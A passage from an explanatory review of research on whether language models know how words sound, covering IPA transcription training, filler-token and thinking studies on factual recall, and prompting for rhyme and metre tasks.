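The method fails if the first transcription is wrong. A model that writes K AH F for *cough* will accept *tough* as a rhyme and reject *off*. The method can also fail if the model does not use what it has written. Copilot told Allen that *cough* and *rough* rhyme after it had already labelled them an eye rhyme.

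### Training a model to transcribe first

Liao and Shi trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions about sound in roughly this way. In their rhyme examples, the answer gives both words in IPA, then whether the endings match, and finally yes or no. The syllable answers list the vowels in the IPA transcription, then give the count. The answers for ARPAbet transcription give the word in IPA, then a symbol-by-symbol conversion.

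Liao and Shi trained the model on 200 examples for rhyme, 500 for syllables and 500 for transcription, mixed with 3,000 general conversations to preserve its other abilities. In each general conversation, they randomly marked up to two words of the question, and the answer began with the IPA for those words, whether or not pronunciation was relevant. For example, an answer about how many leaves a tree drops in February starts with the pronunciations of *every* and *leaves*.

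They used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to some of them. They added to only the matrices that compute queries and values in the attention heads, for a total of about 3.4 million trained parameters, or 0.04% of the model.

The trained model did better than the original on all three tasks, but its score fell from 69.9% to 68.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 65.3% to 64.4% on 12 subjects from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Scores varied by about half a point between runs, so these small losses are somewhat uncertain.

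Putting slashes between letters was much less useful. It had helped the rhyme probe but did not reliably help models say whether two words rhyme. One likely reason is that slashes reveal only spelling. For example, *c/o/u/g/h* and *t/o/u/g/h* show that the words share four letters, which wrongly suggests that they rhyme. Another is that Liao and Shi trained a new probe on the words with slashes, whereas the models had to answer without any training on that format.

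The IPA model did have practice, so the contrast with slashes does not prove that writing the sounds down made the difference. Liao and Shi changed the model's weights and the form of its answers at the same time. They compared the trained model with models they had asked to answer in a fixed format. They did not ask the original model to write IPA first, or train another copy on the same questions with bare answers. Either comparison would help show how much of the gain came from the written transcription.

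### Simple facts

Writing helps with a rhyme because finding one takes several steps, but thinking also helps models answer questions that take only one step. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, all of which can run with thinking on or off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions, 1,000 from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions.

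With thinking on, all three models found a correct answer to more questions, regardless of the number of samples. For Qwen on SimpleQA-Verified, the share of questions it answered correctly at least once nearly doubled in some cases. Questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning did not benefit more than simple ones, though few questions had those labels. The main benefit therefore doesn't seem to come from breaking a question into parts.

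To find out why thinking improved accuracy, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so switching to thinking mode cannot explain the whole gain. Elsewhere in the study, normal thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9%. If these figures are comparable, meaningless filler accounts for most of the improvement on a first attempt. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit shrank when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

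Fixed filler cannot get around the depth limit of a forward pass, although Gekhman and colleagues describe extra tokens as a way to do so. The filler words are the same whatever the model computes, so they carry no result from the last layer back to the first. Filler instead adds positions where the layers can look up different things, and the model can attend to all of these positions when it answers. The gain suggests that a single pass sometimes has too few positions for these lookups, which is a different problem from having too few layers.

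The content of the thinking mattered too. The researchers extracted the facts Gemini had written while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the benefit over many samples and worked considerably better than filler of similar length.

Without reasoning first, Gemini named the wrong man when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. It answered correctly when given a list of the first nine kings that it had written earlier. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to priming in people, where thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall. The model may also have learned the kings in order, like the alphabet, so that seeing the first nine helps it recall the tenth.

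Writing down a false fact makes a wrong answer more likely. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every fact in the thinking was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. A wrong transcription could similarly make the model fail at a rhyme it might otherwise have got right.

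The study did not include pronunciation, but a filler test would be easy to run on rhyme. If "Let me think." helped as much as a written transcription does, the transcription's content would not explain the improvement.

### Prompts and reasoning models on verse

Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025), in *P-CoT*, tried to improve 12 models' answers on PhonologyBench without changing any weights. Their prompt presented worked examples as a conversation between a teacher and a student. The teacher defined the task and broke it into parts, such as finding the vowel sounds in each word before counting syllables. The researchers also gave the models the same examples without the conversation.

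| Task and model | No examples | Five plain examples | Five examples as a lesson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rhymes for common words, Mistral 7B | 26.8% | 27.9% | 78.8% |
| Rhymes for common words, GPT-4o | 73.0% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| Syllables, Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 13.3% | 39.6% |
| Syllables, GPT-4o | 20.8% | 19.5% | 19.8% |
| Transcribing common words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.6% | 79.8% | 82.2% |
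| Transcribing common words, Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6% | 22.3% | 16.6% |

Plain examples produced nearly all of the gain in Claude's transcriptions, probably because they showed which notation the test expects. They did almost nothing for Mistral's rhymes, but the lesson nearly tripled its score. Five examples cannot teach a model how some 200 other words sound, so Mistral must already have been able to find most of these rhymes. The lesson may have helped by making Mistral work in steps, or just by explaining what counts as a rhyme. Jang and colleagues report consistent improvement, but the lesson made Qwen2.5 7B worse at transcription and barely changed how well GPT-4o counted syllables.

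Results for Greek are mixed. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, the prompt that helped GPT-4o so much asked for explicit reasoning, but the same request reduced Llama 3.3 70B's correct answers from 6 out of 26 to 2. The paper also concludes that Claude 4.5 does its best only when asked to reason, yet it reports the same score, 53.8%, for a prompt that did not ask for reasoning.

Checking the rhymes with a program was more effective. When Claude 3.7 wrote Greek poems to a specified rhyme scheme, only 1 of 26 met all the requirements. With a program that reported errors and let it try again up to 15 times, 19 did. Repetition could explain some of the improvement. If every attempt had a 1 in 26 chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 44% of the time without feedback. Where feedback did help, the missing information came from the program, so the result is weak evidence of what Claude had stored.

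Thinking has so far given models no advantage with metre, though the evidence is very limited. Calegario and Valença (2026), in *Who Can Scan a Verse?*, asked models to divide Portuguese verses into poetic syllables and mark the stresses. This depends on sound, since neighbouring vowels can merge across words, so *quinze anos* has four syllables in ordinary speech but three in verse. Nine reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced no exact matches.

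The test had only ten verses, and the failures included answers that ran out of space, empty replies and the wrong notation. An exact match required every marker to be right, so a model could analyse a verse correctly and still score zero. None of the nine models was tested on the main set of 500 verses, so we can't directly compare one model with and without thinking. On that set, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 7,040 examples got 82.4% of verses exactly right.

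### Drawing out, teaching and inferring

A model may improve after training or a new prompt for three reasons. It may have already stored the information but been unable to express it before. The training or prompt may have supplied the information. Or the model may work out the answer from other things it has learned, such as a spelling rule, and do so more reliably when it can write down the steps.

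A model's score before training cannot show whether it has a hidden ability, because *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that models with and without the ability can start from the same score. The paper suggests that the amount of training needed is more informative, since a hidden ability may take very little data to bring out. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) gives some support for this. In that study, models trained on the code numbers of medical terms learned a code fastest if they had shown some knowledge of it beforehand, even though it was not reliably their most probable answer.

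The abstract of Liao and Shi's 2025 workshop version says that their method uses pronunciation knowledge from the model's original training, but their 2026 paper says that it "infuses phonological awareness" into models.

Although the training set is small, it contains roughly 4,400 transcriptions, counting the examples for the three tasks and the conversations, which average about one transcribed word each. That is enough to teach the model the common correspondences between English letters and sounds, as well as the notation.

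Liao and Shi kept their test words out of the examples for the sound tasks, so those examples did not supply the answers. They do not mention removing test words from the conversations, and the random selection could easily have included some, since the test set and the conversations both contain common English words. The kind of word tested matters more than this separation, because even with a fully separate test set, a model can get a new word right either by recalling its sound or by applying a rule.

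| Test word | What a correct transcription after training could mean |
| --- | --- |
| Any word from the training examples | The model memorised the answer during training |
| A new regular word, such as *lake* | The model recalled the sound or applied a rule |
| A made-up word, such as *dake* | The model applied a rule or an analogy, which it may have learned before or during the training |
| A new irregular word, such as *cough* | The model probably recalled a sound it had already stored |

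A model cannot recall the pronunciation of a made-up word. The Waterloo thesis *Investigating LLM’s Knowledge about English G2P Rules and Pronunciation with Pseudo-words* tested existing models on such words, but it did not train the models to write IPA. Irregular words are useful for the opposite reason, because their pronunciation usually cannot be inferred from other words. For example, no rule learned from *tough*, *dough* and *through* would give the vowel and final sound of *cough*, so a model that gets *cough* right after training on other words had most likely learned its pronunciation before that training. Liao and Shi probably tested some irregular words, but they do not report results for them separately.

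The evidence on facts has a similar gap. Gekhman and colleagues removed answers from the lists of facts they supplied, but a list can still make an answer easier to infer, as the nine kings do. Calderon and colleagues also could not rule out that models inferred the facts they recovered by thinking. Neither study used facts that would be impossible to infer.

Researchers could separate the three causes with an experiment on pronunciation. They could train one copy of a model on a few dozen IPA examples and another on several thousand, keeping the irregular test words out of both sets. They could then test each copy on irregular and made-up words, both when it transcribes the words first and when it answers immediately. If a few dozen examples were enough for irregular words, the training would mainly draw out stored sounds. If made-up words improved only with several thousand, the larger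 set would also teach rules. If a copy judged *cough* and *tough* correctly only after transcribing them, the benefit would come from writing the sounds down.
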